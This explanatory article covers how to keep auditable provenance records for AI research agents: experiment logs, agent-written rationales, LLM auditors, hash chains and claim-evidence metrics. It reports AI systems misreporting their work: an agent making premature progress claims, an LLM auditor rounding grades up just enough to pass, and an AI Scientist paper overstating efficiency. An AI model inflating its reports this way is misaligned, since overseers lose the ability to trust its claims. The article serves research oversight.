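| Code hash | 41c9 | 9d02 | e63a |
| Parent | baseline, b7e0 | baseline, b7e0 | baseline, b7e0 |
| Exact change | layer width 256 → 512 | learning rate 0.001 → 0.003 | label smoothing 0 → 0.1 |
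| Reason, written before the run | Training error is still high, so a wider model should gain 1 point. | The model is still improving when training ends, so faster learning should gain 0.5 points. | The model is overconfident, so smoothing should gain 0.5 points. |
| Evaluator | version 2, 5f18 | version 2, 5f18 | version 2, 5f18 |
| Seeds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result | out of memory at the first step, no score | 79.1% (−0.9) | 80.2% (+0.2) |
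| Decision | dropped | reverted | kept, because the rule accepts any higher score |
| Interpretation, added afterwards | No evidence about width. Halving the batch size might make it fit. | Probably harmful at this setting. The loss is about twice the noise in a comparison. | Too close to call. Two runs of identical code often differ by this much. |

A real record would link to the complete edit and give the time of each entry. C gained 0.2 points against a predicted 0.5, which is within noise of both the prediction and zero.

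Suppose the agent later reruns C with a second seed and gets 79.9%. C's average falls to 80.05%, almost the same as the baseline's score. The log should include the new score and a new interpretation without replacing the old ones. It still has to show that the agent kept C when its score was 80.2%, because that decision explains why the agent built D on C.

### Logs too long to read

In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026), an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol proved theorems about how many attention heads a simple model needs to compute a given function. The research took about 9.6 hours, and the run's log has 949 tool calls. The agent produced 640,000 tokens, half of them reasoning. Reading the half that isn't reasoning would take about 16 hours, longer than the research took, assuming three words for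 every four tokens and a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

The log includes premature claims of progress. The agent repeated an incorrect explanation before correcting it, and it announced a new bound, then removed it because an existing one was stronger. It also spent long periods monitoring searches that had stalled. These errors didn't affect the published theorems, which the researchers verified with the proof checker Lean. No proof checker can verify an explanation of why a neural network design works, so a similar mistake in such an explanation could reach the final paper.

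The agent kept a separate list of thirteen families of approaches and the status of each. This list is much quicker to read, but it depends on the agent's own judgment of which approaches had failed. Viswanathan and colleagues propose a separate monitor that would flag repetition and unsupported claims, but have not tested one. The log also comes from a later run, after the agent had already obtained the results in an earlier one, so it shows how an agent can reach these theorems but not how one first reached them.

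Most readers would not need to read a whole log if they could search it. Yin and colleagues say software should be able to answer questions from the records, such as which final claims lack support or which ancestors led to the best candidate. They also suggest recording only an identifier and a hash for most files and keeping detailed links to evidence for selected claims.

### Explanations written by the agent

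A language model writes the "reason" field, which may not describe what led the model to make the change. But the field contains a prediction made before the run, so the example records store it separately from the later interpretation.

The Agent-Native Research Artifact labels each event's origin as stated by the user, suggested by the AI, executed by the AI, or revised by the user. Its rules for promoting an observation to a formal claim are looser. Five turns on another topic count as sufficient evidence that the researcher considers a matter settled, so an observation could become a claim because the researcher forgot about it. However, an AI suggestion keeps its label until the researcher explicitly confirms it.

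A second language model can check such claims, with mixed reliability. Liu and colleagues planted 115 errors in 23 artifacts, and their auditor found 95. It caught every fabricated or exaggerated claim, but only 5 of the 23 experiments that pointed to nonexistent claims, an error ordinary code could find. In 17 of the 23 artifacts, it rounded its overall grade up just enough to pass. They conclude that a language model should list problems and ordinary code should calculate the verdict.

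### Tampering, storage and disclosure

To make later edits visible, Yin and colleagues suggest signing the records and linking them in a hash chain. Each record's hash then also depends on the previous one:

hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Changing an old record changes its hash and every later hash. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so someone outside the project needs a copy of the latest hash to detect the change. The hash chain also can't show that a record was true when someone wrote it.

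Storing the code of every candidate takes little space. In ConflictGuide's image-compression search, each source file could be at most 96 kilobytes and a round had up to 300 candidates, so the code for a round takes less than 30 megabytes. Saving every trained model as well could take about 10 gigabytes, since each model could have up to 8 million parameters, at four bytes per parameter. Researchers can usually skip saving the models if they have the code, data and seeds to retrain them.

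Disclosure is harder to solve because a log can also reveal unpublished ideas and a company's plans. Under the proposed profile, a project can hide a record's contents but must leave the record in place, so readers can tell private evidence from missing evidence. Even then, a competitor might learn how many experiments a laboratory ran and when. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not yet have detailed access controls for the trace folder.

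### Measuring whether readers can trace a claim

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, also argue that plain logs are not enough. They cite a paper by The AI Scientist that claimed better training efficiency although its method used 23% more computation. Evaluators spent hours going through the code and logs to find out what the system had actually optimized. The proposed remedy is to store links between claims and evidence and measure their quality in four ways:

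- coverage = claims with a complete path to evidence / all claims
- soundness = citations that support their claim / all citations
- contradiction transparency = conflicts reported / conflicts in the evidence
- audit effort = average minutes an expert needs to check a claim

Rasheed and colleagues designed these measures for agents that write reports from published sources. They illustrated the measures with a worked example and did not score a real system. The measures can also apply to search logs. Suppose a report on the invented log makes three claims: D scored 81.5%, C improved the baseline, and D's gate filters out noise. If each claim links to the correct run, coverage is 100%. Soundness is one in three, because the runs fully support only the first claim. A checker without information about the seed noise would probably also accept the second claim, since C's 80.2% is higher than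 the baseline's 80.0%.

The other two measures have practical problems. Contradiction transparency requires counting all the conflicts in the evidence, including those that nobody has noticed. Measuring audit effort takes experts' time, so Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating it from the number of steps and sources behind each claim. By that estimate, a claim that rests on one lucky run would look easier to check than one supported by ten seeds and an ablation.
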